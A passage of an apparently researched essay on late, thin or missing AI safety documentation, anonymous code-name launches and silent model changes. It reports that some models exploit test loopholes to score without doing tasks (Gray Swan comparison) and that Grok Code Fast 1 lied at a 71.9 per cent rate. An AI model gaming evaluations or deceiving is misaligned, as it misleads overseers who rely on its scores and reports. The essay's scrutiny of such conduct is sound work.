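Some entries are ranges because developers often date a card by its latest revision. The Grok 4 card is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025" and has no original publication date. Google replaced its April card with a longer one in May and changed the model's name from "Preview" to "Experimental". Anyone reading these cards a year later will struggle to work out what the public knew on a given day. Developers could easily prevent this by including the first publication date and a list of revisions.

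A safety document published soon after a model's release may still not be useful. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and safety experts complained about the length of its model card and its lack of detail.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model. Journalists at Fortune magazine asked where the safety report was. On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before release and that documents were "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published a model card, according to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Google also did not answer when Fortune asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British testers.

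Critics pointed to three sets of voluntary promises that Google had made:

- At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing.
- Under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023, it committed itself to reporting publicly what its advanced systems could do, where they fell short and which uses were appropriate.
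- In Seoul in May 2024, it promised public transparency about its risk assessments and an account of how outsiders, including governments, took part in them. It could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, but was to share more with its home government.

Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". The passages Nolan and Kahn quote contain no deadline, so whether Google broke its commitments depends on whether a preview counts as a public release and how late a report may be. Google's case is arguable on the wording but weaker on the purpose, because the White House promise was to report tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", and the public had been using this model for weeks. Google was also making it widely available to American college students, which is hard to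 reconcile with treating it as a limited experiment.

The card published on 16 April was six pages long. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called it "meager". He objected mainly to the missing test results, such as details of attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that he saw two possible explanations. Google might have released the model before finishing its safety tests, and might still not have finished them. Or it might have finished the tests and adopted a policy of withholding the results until all Google users had the model.

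By 9 May the card had grown to 17 pages, about half of them on dangerous capabilities, with information that readers had not had before. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause serious harm unless Google adds protections. Google also sets a lower alert threshold for each level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it passed the alert threshold for giving significant help with major cyberattacks. Google thought a revision within the next few months might reach the critical level, and said it was testing more often and speeding up its protections.

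Companies that defend computer networks would have wanted this information in March. It was available by 9 May at the latest, 45 days after the model became public.

The May card is also relevant to Bankston's suspicion but doesn't settle it. In it, Google says it chooses its alert thresholds so that, if one model stays below them, it can assume that models built before the next round of tests will stay below the critical levels. Tests of Gemini 2.0 had therefore given it confidence about Gemini 2.5. This rule allowed Google to release Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing dangerous-capability tests on the model itself. The spokesperson's 2 April statement mentioned "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", which the card lists separately from the Frontier Safety Framework tests. The card gives no dates for any of the tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google had the framework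 results when it opened the model to the public.

Google applied the same reasoning to the version it released on 6 May. It repeated some of the cybersecurity tests, because the March version had crossed the alert threshold for cybersecurity, and checked child safety again. For biological and other weapons, AI research and deceptive behaviour, it relied on the March results, and the summary table lists "N/A" for the new version. The lag for the May version was short partly because Google had little new to report. Retesting everything every six weeks would be expensive, and reusing results is sensible if capabilities grow gradually. It is riskier if a small revision produces a large jump in capability. Google tries to guard against this by also testing when it notices an exceptional jump.

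Even the longer card has gaps that make it hard for outsiders to check Google's conclusions. External testers examined the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but Google reported only its own tests. It also reported its content-safety results as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The March version broke Google's rules in text conversations 7 percentage points less often, but a reader cannot tell whether the rate fell from 8 per cent to 1 or from 40 to 33.

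Bankston also objected to Google's plan to publish one full report per model family. Developers often adapt a model for uses such as coding or cybersecurity, and a family report might not cover the adapted version, which can behave quite differently from the original. Google replaced the March version within six weeks, and a long report takes time to write. That is a practical reason not to write a full report for every version, but it supports publishing shorter documents more often.

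### GPT-4.1 and the "frontier" exemption

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same month and said it would publish no safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI did publish a safety report for its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

Developers have limited time for testing and should spend most of it on their most capable models. A short note may be enough for a safer or weaker version of a well-studied model.

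GPT-4.1 fitted that description poorly. OpenAI advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model. OpenAI's safety evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, but they were below the level at which it would have withheld the model. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside the company could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with its best model, but the relevant comparison for safety was with the most similar model it had already documented. The exemption also covers more models each time OpenAI builds a stronger one, because other models stop being "frontier" even though they are as capable as before.

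Google said its safety report would come later, whereas OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need one. Under OpenAI's exemption, no report would have followed at any later stage of release.

### Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 late on 9 July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI sets AI benchmark records with new reasoning-optimized Grok 4* (2025). Earlier that week, xAI's chatbot on the social network X had posted a series of antisemitic replies. The new model had no card and no label marking it as a test version. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noticed the next day that the card was missing, and Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025) reported that it was still missing on 17 July.

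When xAI eventually published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), it named biology as the area of highest concern. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, human experts scored 22.1 per cent, while the web version of Grok 4 scored 71 per cent and the version for programmers 60 per cent. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the two versions scored 44 and 47 per cent, against 38.4 per cent for experts. xAI noted that these tests measure knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, not the likelihood that anyone will. The company had put filters on all its products to block help with the critical steps.

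Besides delaying information, a late card can leave readers unsure which protections a model had at launch. In the August card, xAI described the versions "now available to our customers" and the protections in place at the time of writing, but it did not say when it had added the filters. Readers therefore cannot tell whether people who used Grok 4 on its first evening faced the same filters as those who used it six weeks later. If xAI had published a card at launch on 9 July, it would have recorded the protections in place then.

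When a developer has set a numerical limit for its models, a model card can let outsiders check whether a model meets it. A week after xAI published a new risk management framework in 2025, it announced Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the framework set a limit of 50 per cent on a test of how often a model lies, and the new model's card gave a rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI argued in the card that this was not a serious concern for a coding model, and that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in dangerous areas. The essay rejected that argument and said that xAI had not directly acknowledged breaking its own rule.

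### Documents for later launches

xAI has since made cards routine. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, states that the company evaluated the model before release. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, describes a model that the public could already use. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers malicious use and loss of control, and reports separately on weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. None of these dates alone establishes the lag, since a card can carry its own date without the date on which the public first got the model.

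SpaceXAI, the name under which xAI now does business, wrote that the primary purpose of its Grok 4.5 card was to detail the model's capabilities and where it is most useful. That purpose is closer to a product guide's than to a safety report's. For Grok 4.6, however, SpaceXAI specified that its results came from the final deployed checkpoint, the version customers receive, unless stated otherwise.

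Google has moved from a six-page card to the 217-page safety report it published for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Paying customers got access on 13 October, so the report came out at most 18 days later and may not have been late at all. The restricted preview had given Google time to prepare documents.

### How common are late or missing results?

Individual cases may be unrepresentative, and researchers have tried to count more widely. The largest count concerns China. In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis published a review of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* gives the main results:

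| Finding | Models | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The first two rows overlap because the nine models are among the 31. Results for the other 22 were not available by launch, so even when these developers published specific results, the public usually had the model first.

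SemiAnalysis recorded each model's public release date, then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports. It counted a disclosure only if it contained a figure or a substantive conclusion about matters such as harmful output, jailbreaks (tricks that defeat a model's safeguards), privacy or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that the developer had tested the model, or apply a flagship model's results to its smaller or adapted versions, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026).

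This last rule is defensible, since variants can behave differently, but it has a large effect on the percentage. A developer that tested its flagship thoroughly, published everything and also released nine smaller versions without separate results would score 10 per cent. A competitor that did the same work but released only the flagship would score 100 per cent. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by safety because they name and divide their versions differently. The total also includes 116 research models and gives a small experimental model the same weight as a leading one.

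The count includes only results that an outside reader can verify, so it leaves out tests that companies keep private. DeepSeek, for instance, says that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but this statement does not count as a result. Some testing by outsiders is equally hard to use. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute, has found serious risks in Chinese models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT reported most of its results without naming the models, so customers can't tell which ones to avoid.

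SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, so the 3.6 per cent figure is not evidence that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones. Leading American companies have published cards for some major launches, but a fair comparison would need to include every small version and minor update they have released since 2021. Under the same rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 would have failed the launch-day test, and GPT-4.1 would have had no result at launch.

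SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though late, covered these areas in May 2025. This finding depends less than the percentage does on how one counts versions, so it is better evidence of a difference between the two countries' leading developers.

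The nearest source for a comparison across countries is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published since 2023. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported on the third edition, from December 2025. That edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

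Two of the indicators, one for capabilities and one for risks, directly concern documentation lag. A developer earns each point only if it evaluated the model before release and disclosed the results "concurrent with release". Other indicators cover whether the developer discloses the stages of a release, names the outside bodies that tested the model beforehand and keeps a public log of changes. The total score also includes indicators on water use, training data and staff structure, so a company could rise in the ranking while still publishing its safety results late.

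The fall from 58 to 40.69 comes partly from a stricter test and partly from companies' unwillingness to take it. The researchers replaced many indicators and made several others harder to satisfy. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of the companies they approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before. But Wan and colleagues also found companies that had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose.

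Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* states that xAI shares no information about its models' risks or the steps it takes to reduce them. This appears to conflict with the Grok 4 card of August 2025, which describes both. The researchers may have assessed an earlier model, or judged the card not detailed enough for the index's indicators. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a separate assessment by a non-profit, is less critical. It placed xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud well behind three leading companies, with major gaps in what they disclosed about risk assessment, but reported signs of improvement at some of the five.

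### Does early public use justify a late report?

Kavukcuoglu's point about Gemini 3, that ordinary use uncovers faults testers miss, is also a serious argument for public previews. Soon after Grok 4 launched, for example, users found that it often looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions about abortion, American immigration law or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, as Scientific American reported. By 15 July, less than a week after the launch, xAI had changed Grok's instructions in response, according to Willison. A safety team working from a list of known dangers might never have looked for this behaviour.

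Public access also lets specialists test a model without the developer's invitation. The security company Gray Swan runs a public comparison of released models, which includes how often each model exploits a loophole in a test to get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання* gives rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself and controls what it publishes. Government testers can also examine downloadable models without an invitation. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

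However, ordinary users mostly find faults that are easy to recognize. Anyone can notice a chatbot searching for its owner's opinions, but few people can judge whether its advice on growing a virus is correct, and someone who wanted that advice for a weapon would not report getting it. Public use is therefore a poor way to find the danger that xAI ranked highest.

Users of an undocumented preview also take on a risk that nobody has described to them. They learn from the word "experimental" that something may go wrong, but not what. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would accept a car or a plane whose maker planned to look into safety later. The comparison fits downloadable models better than hosted ones, which a developer can correct within hours. In either case, a later correction does not help someone the model has already harmed,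 and that person may never have used the model or seen the label.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The benefits of early use are a reason to open a model early, but they don't justify publishing its safety document late, because users would find just as many faults if they could read it. They might find more, since outside biologists who had seen Grok 4's virology scores in July would have known where to test its filters.

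A developer that publishes late therefore needs some other justification. The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold particular details that could help an attacker, but not a whole document. A company can publish a few pages on launch day even if a full report takes time to write and a fast-changing preview may make it obsolete. The most troubling possibility, which Bankston raised about Google, is that the tests are unfinished. A company in that position should at least say so at launch, so that people can decide whether to use the model anyway.

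According to Google's model card, an internal body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, reviewed the results of the assurance evaluations and made the release decisions. Those results existed when the council approved the preview, so Google could have published a summary of them with the model on 25 March 2025 without running any more tests.

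## Anonymous launches under code names

When Google and xAI published safety documents late, journalists knew which company to ask for them. After an anonymous launch, they don't know whom to ask, because the developer may not identify itself for days, if ever. Outsiders can examine the model before its official release, but they cannot look up its safety record without knowing who made it.

### Comparison sites and gateways

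Developers launch models anonymously through two main channels. The first is the comparison site. The best known is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena uses the votes to score each model and publishes a ranking that journalists and investors follow closely.

Voters on Arena are not supposed to know which model they are judging, so developers can easily test unreleased models there under code names. OpenAI tested GPT-5 as "summit" and Google tested an image model as "Nano Banana", according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. By May 2025, Arena had run more than 300 pre-release tests.

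The second channel is the gateway, a service that connects programmers to many companies' models through one interface. OpenRouter, the main example, calls its anonymous listings "stealth models". They are often free, and people use them for real work. Much of the traffic comes from coding agents, programs that let a model read files, run commands and keep working for hours.

Anonymity lets developers collect opinions that aren't influenced by their brand, and fix faults before they attach their name to the model, as NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral* explained. They also get many realistic prompts, and free publicity if people start guessing who made the model. Google's code name caught on so well that Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists a later model as "gemini-nano-banana-2.1".

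Feedback from a gateway is less neutral than feedback from a comparison site. A free model attracts users who would not pay for it, so heavy use is weak evidence that they prefer it to a paid competitor.

Users give their data in exchange for access to these models. Arena removes personal and sensitive details from conversations with unreleased models before sharing them with the developers. OpenRouter's terms vary by listing. *How to Use GLM-5.3-Flash*, a guide on a software vendor's blog, reports that most anonymous listings let the provider train on what users send.

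### Meta's 27 variants

The fullest study of anonymous testing is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues. They combined several sets of Arena data, covering 2 million battles (pairs of answers put to a vote), 243 models and 42 providers. To find unreleased models, they collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model's answers consistently named the same company, they attributed the model to that company.

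They used this method to find 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in March 2025, the month before Meta released Llama 4. Google had ten over the three months. Another 16 variants on Arena's leaderboard for image understanding brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private tests by academic laboratories.

These counts are approximate, since a model can be wrong about its own origin. The study also covered a period when Meta was preparing a launch, which makes Meta look unusually active. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this.

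Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of the variants they tested, so a company could test many, keep the one with the best score and drop the rest. Singh and colleagues argued that this inflates the company's ranking even if its variants are all equally good.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

An Arena score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it includes some luck. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, and the random error in each score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average score will be about right, but the highest will usually belong to a variant that was lucky. The largest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, almost exactly 2 standard deviations above the mean, so the top variant will score about 20 points above its true level on average.

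| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants. More votes also reduce the benefit. Four times as many votes per variant would halve the random error, and the best of 27 variants would then score only 10 points too high.

On Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 20 points should win only about 53 per cent of their battles. But scores are close together, so a small lead can be worth several places. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models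 between them.

The margins of error in the first experiment were about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95 per cent intervals, they imply a standard deviation of 10 or 11 points, close to the figure in the calculation above. More votes would reduce it.

Private testing also brings in data. Cohere increased its share of the prompts from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent by running three variants instead of one. To measure the effect of such data, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0, 30 and 70 per cent Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, the copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of comparisons with a Llama model. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. The training improved their answers to the kind of question people ask on Arena, with no sign of broader improvement.

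### The operators' reply and the current rules

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the benefit shrinks to nothing as new users vote on the released model. It rightly objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in a simulation that showed a much larger gain. The study also gives two sizes for the simulated gain, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another, which cannot both come from the same assumptions.

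LMArena's own figure, an excess of 11 points from 50 equally good variants, confirms that the effect exists. It corresponds to a random error of about 5 points, half the error assumed in the table. The two sides therefore disagree about how large the bias is and how long it lasts. Fresh votes remove the bias, but companies advertise their rank on launch day, when few have come in.

The operators also pointed out that the margins of error for Cohere's two identical entries overlapped, so the difference in their scores was statistical noise. Singh and colleagues would agree, since they objected that a company could pick whichever entry scored higher by chance. LMArena's better argument is that variants usually differ, and that testing helps a company find the one people like best. In that case, part of the higher score is a real improvement.

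On fairness, LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also rejected the conclusions about training data, because a language model, rather than human voters, judges ArenaHard.

In Meta's case, the public was misled about which model had been tested, as well as about the role of luck. The Llama 4 version that did well on Arena was customised to please human voters and differed from the one Meta released for download. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and changed their rules.

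As of late October 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allow most of what the study criticised. An unreleased model gets an anonymous label and stays on the site until it has at least 1,000 votes or its developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the results privately to the developer and removes the model. A developer may test several variants, with no maximum, although Singh and colleagues had suggested a limit of three at a time. They had also asked Arena to publish every score permanently, but it publishes scores only for publicly available models.

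Two safeguards are stronger than before. If a model was tested anonymously and later released, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it receives enough new votes, though it does not say how many. A developer that wants an early score under the model's own name must promise publicly to release it within two weeks and confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can test it again. This rule would have covered a case like Llama 4, but it does not address variants that a developer tests under code names and never releases.

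Arena also has a commercial interest in these tests. According to Sacra, which publishes research for investors, AI laboratories can pay Arena to evaluate unreleased checkpoints with its users. Arena would therefore lose business if private results were banned, though this doesn't show that it favours its customers in the ranking.

### Pony Alpha, Hunter Alpha and Ox Alpha

Three anonymous models on OpenRouter in 2026 show how many people may use a model before they learn who made it.

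| Code name | First appeared | Recorded use while anonymous | Developer and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | February 2026 | More than 40 billion tokens on the first day | Z.ai, GLM-5 |
| Hunter Alpha | 11 March 2026 | More than 160 billion tokens by 15 March | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Pro |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August 2026 | About 23 trillion tokens in six days | Z.ai, GLM-5.3-Flash |

Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, confirmed after five days that Pony Alpha was part of its GLM-5 system. In a preliminary count from its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), 45 per cent of users' guesses were correct, while 25 per cent named Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 20 per cent DeepSeek and 10 per cent Grok. Z.ai wrote that anonymity had let it "transcend geopolitical biases", meaning that people had judged the model without knowing it was Chinese.

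American companies have also released models anonymously. A blog post also titled *GLM-5* identifies two earlier anonymous models on OpenRouter, Quasar Alpha and Sherlock Alpha, as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, so some members of the public were using the model without one even before OpenAI released it under its own name.

Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* described widespread speculation that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's next model. The chatbot told Reuters it was Chinese and that its training data ended in May 2025, the same date that DeepSeek's chatbot gave. It would not name its developer. A notice on its page warned that the provider logged all prompts and answers and might use them to improve the model. *The Anonymous 'Hunter Alpha' AI That Broke OpenRouter Benchmarks* later reported that the model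 belonged to Xiaomi, a Chinese company better known for its phones.

Ox Alpha was far bigger. It was free, could take in about a million tokens at once, and appeared on both OpenRouter and OpenCode, a coding agent. OpenCode said the unnamed provider could process 100 trillion tokens a day. On 26 August Z.ai told Bloomberg that the model was GLM-5.3-Flash, and it published the weights the same day, according to News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026). OpenRouter's listing now also identifies Z.ai as the developer.

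Counts of Ox Alpha's use vary with the period and the platform. News Anyway reported about 23 trillion tokens over six days on OpenRouter. 24 Канал's Ukrainian report *Тепер ми знаємо, хто стояв за вірусною ШІ-моделлю Ox Alpha* gave 27.2 trillion tokens and 343 million requests in a week. Z.ai counted 62 trillion tokens across OpenRouter and OpenCode, according to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*. The lowest of these figures is more than a hundred times Hunter Alpha's.

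The Ukrainian figures average about 79,000 tokens per request, roughly the length of a short novel. Coding agents resend the earlier conversation at each step, so much of this text was repeated. The average still suggests that people were giving the model large amounts of code.

Users were told different things about what happened to that code, depending on which page they read. According to OpenRouter's listing for the model, *Ox Alpha* (2026), the provider kept prompts and answers but did not train on them. OpenRouter's general terms for anonymous models also allow training, while OpenCode advertised that the provider kept nothing, as SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) pointed out. The promises on OpenRouter and OpenCode might both have been true, but users could not check either or find out which company had made them.

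Z.ai said in a blog post that it had wanted to test the system and collect feedback, according to NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved*. The launch also showed investors that the company could serve a popular model entirely on Chinese chips, and its shares closed more than 12 per cent higher in the session after the announcement.

### Identifying a model by its technical traces

Developers trying to identify who made Ox Alpha started with its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Companies build tokenizers with different vocabularies, so the same sentence may be 20 tokens for one model and 23 for another. Model services usually report the count because customers pay by the token. A tester can send the same unusual strings to the unidentified model and to known models, then compare the counts. If the provider adds hidden instructions to every prompt, each count rises by the same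 amount, which the tester can subtract.

Error messages provide a second clue, because the server answers a tester's faulty request with a code and wording that the company's engineers wrote.

The developer known as unclecode combined such checks in a tool called modelprint, which sends nine probes to a model. SiliconANGLE reported that Ox Alpha matched Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on six of the nine, including all four token counts. No other company's closest model matched more than two of those four. International Business Times Australia's *Mystery AI Model 'Ox Alpha' Draws Developers With Free Access* described another analysis, which found that all 30 token counts matched, as did the error code, 1214. But one tester thought the token counts pointed to an encoding that OpenAI had created, and another suspected Microsoft.

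Most of the evidence pointed to Z.ai, which was the developer. But unclecode had warned that "matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity". A company can download another company's open model, train it further and keep its tokenizer, so that the new model produces the same token counts as the original. Error messages may come from whoever runs the servers, who may not be the developer. A developer that wants to stay hidden can also change the messages or stop reporting exact counts.

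People can correctly guess which company made an anonymous model and still misidentify the model. Ox Alpha's traces matched GLM-5.3, but the model was GLM-5.3-Flash, a different one in the same series. Anyone who relied on that match to look up safety results for GLM-5.3 would have been reading about the wrong model.

Differences can be more informative than matches. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent AI tests, told Reuters that Hunter Alpha was probably not DeepSeek's new model because its tokens and architecture behaved differently from those of DeepSeek's existing systems. He was right. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought the model's style of reasoning was probably the strongest signal and hard to disguise. Style is weaker evidence than he suggested, since companies can train a model on the outputs of another one, and it will pick up some of the other's habits. (Researchers use related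 statistical tests to detect unannounced changes to a model.)

### Accountability while the developer is unknown

Outsiders can test an anonymous model without being vetted, unlike the partners in a restricted preview. Anyone with an OpenRouter account could try Ox Alpha on its first day and publish their results without the developer's approval.

Testers can also correct early results quickly. Ben Davis, a developer, ran Ox Alpha on ten software tasks, and it scored above 80 per cent, against 65 per cent for Claude Fable 5. He warned that ten tasks were too few. He then ran the full set, before Z.ai had said anything, and Ox Alpha scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on a mid-range setting, SiliconANGLE reported.

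The tests that attracted attention measured how well the model wrote code. Anyone checking whether it would help with a cyberattack had to work without the developer's test results, a list of known weaknesses or a description of the safeguards. A tester who found a serious flaw had no known developer to report it to. OpenRouter said it only passed requests on and was not the model's developer, owner or operator.

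Users take a greater risk on a gateway than on Arena, where they mostly read answers and vote. According to 24 Канал, one person let Ox Alpha work alone for four and a half hours, and it wrote a product, bought a web domain, set up cloud services and put the site online. That person had trusted an unknown company's model with money and accounts, and would not have known whom to hold responsible if the model had put a security hole in the code, by accident or by design.

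Anonymity also creates legal problems for businesses. The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* noted that European data protection law requires a contract with a named processor, which is impossible if the provider is anonymous. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu AI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. An American company that would have taken legal advice before sending its code to Zhipu had no reason to do so for Ox Alpha.

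Public promises are also hard to enforce when a model's developer is anonymous. Critics could hold Google to its voluntary commitments in 2025 because they knew Gemini was Google's model. While Ox Alpha was anonymous, the public could not check whether its developer had promised to test its models or had kept that promise.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 through its own services on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks for more safety evaluation and hardening, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The model scored 54.4 per cent on the hacking test ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score. Six days after the release, Z.ai anonymously gave the public nearly unlimited free use of a related model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Z.ai may well have tested that model first, and it may be less capable of attacks.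 Z.ai could also still have withdrawn it, because it kept the weights back until it revealed the model's name. But anonymity prevented users who knew about the GLM-5.3 delay from connecting the two models and asking about these points.

Once a developer claims a model as its own, outsiders can connect their earlier findings to it if the released version is the one they tested. But developers choose which models to claim, and they have more reason to claim successes. If Ox Alpha had done something alarming in its first week, Z.ai could have taken it down and said nothing. This selection can inflate a company's reputation, just as picking the best of 27 scores inflates the result. Arena's users talked to all 27 of Meta's variants, but if any variant gave a dangerous answer, the public has no record linking it to Meta.

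A developer could keep its name secret and still publish a short safety document under the code name, with the main test results and a contact address for reporting faults. OpenRouter and Arena could require this document before listing an anonymous model. They could also keep the developer's identity on file and disclose it if the model causes serious harm. The developer would still get unbiased feedback, because Arena voters would not see the document until they had voted.

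## Unannounced changes to models already in use

Users of Ox Alpha did not know which company had made it. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude do, but they can't tell from the product name alone which version of the model is answering.

### How one name comes to cover several models

A hosted model consists of weights, instructions and the software that runs them. A company can change any of these without changing the name:

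- New weights: the developer trains the model further, for instance to adjust its tone or to block a newly discovered jailbreak.
- New instructions: most chatbots receive a hidden text, called the system prompt, before the user's message. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on X ran with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the other.
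- Compression: a provider can store each weight less precisely, which is called quantisation. The model then costs less to run but may answer less well.
- Routing: a provider may send some requests to a smaller model when traffic is heavy.
- Faults: a bug in the serving software can spoil the answers of a model whose weights have not changed.

Any company can host a model whose weights are public, so the provider may not be the developer. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models and found that only two disclosed a cost-saving measure that would alter the models' answers.

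### Dated versions, moving names and retirement dates

Providers offer some stability through the names that programmers put in their requests.

| What the provider offers | Example | What it means for a researcher repeating a test |
|---|---|---|
| Dated version | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | The weights should be the same as before, though the serving software may differ |
| Moving name | chatgpt-4o-latest | The model may have changed since the first test, and the old one may be out of reach |
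| Retirement date | 19 June 2025, for the May preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro | After this date, customers can no longer run the test on that version |

The retirement date in the table comes from an e-mail that a customer described in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, a thread on Google's developer forum. That date was 44 days after the preview's release. Academic review usually takes longer than that, so a study of this version could be impossible to repeat by the time it was published.

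Some researchers may lose access to a model before others. In 2026 a customer complained in *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"* that Google had closed the model to new customers before its announced retirement date of 16 October. Existing customers could still rerun their experiments, but anyone who opened an account to check the results could not.

### The redirected Gemini preview

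When Google released the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 05-06, it redirected gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, a name for the March version, to the new model. Programs that requested the March model by that name then received the May one. *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a long complaint on the developer forum, called this a silent redirection and a breach of trust.

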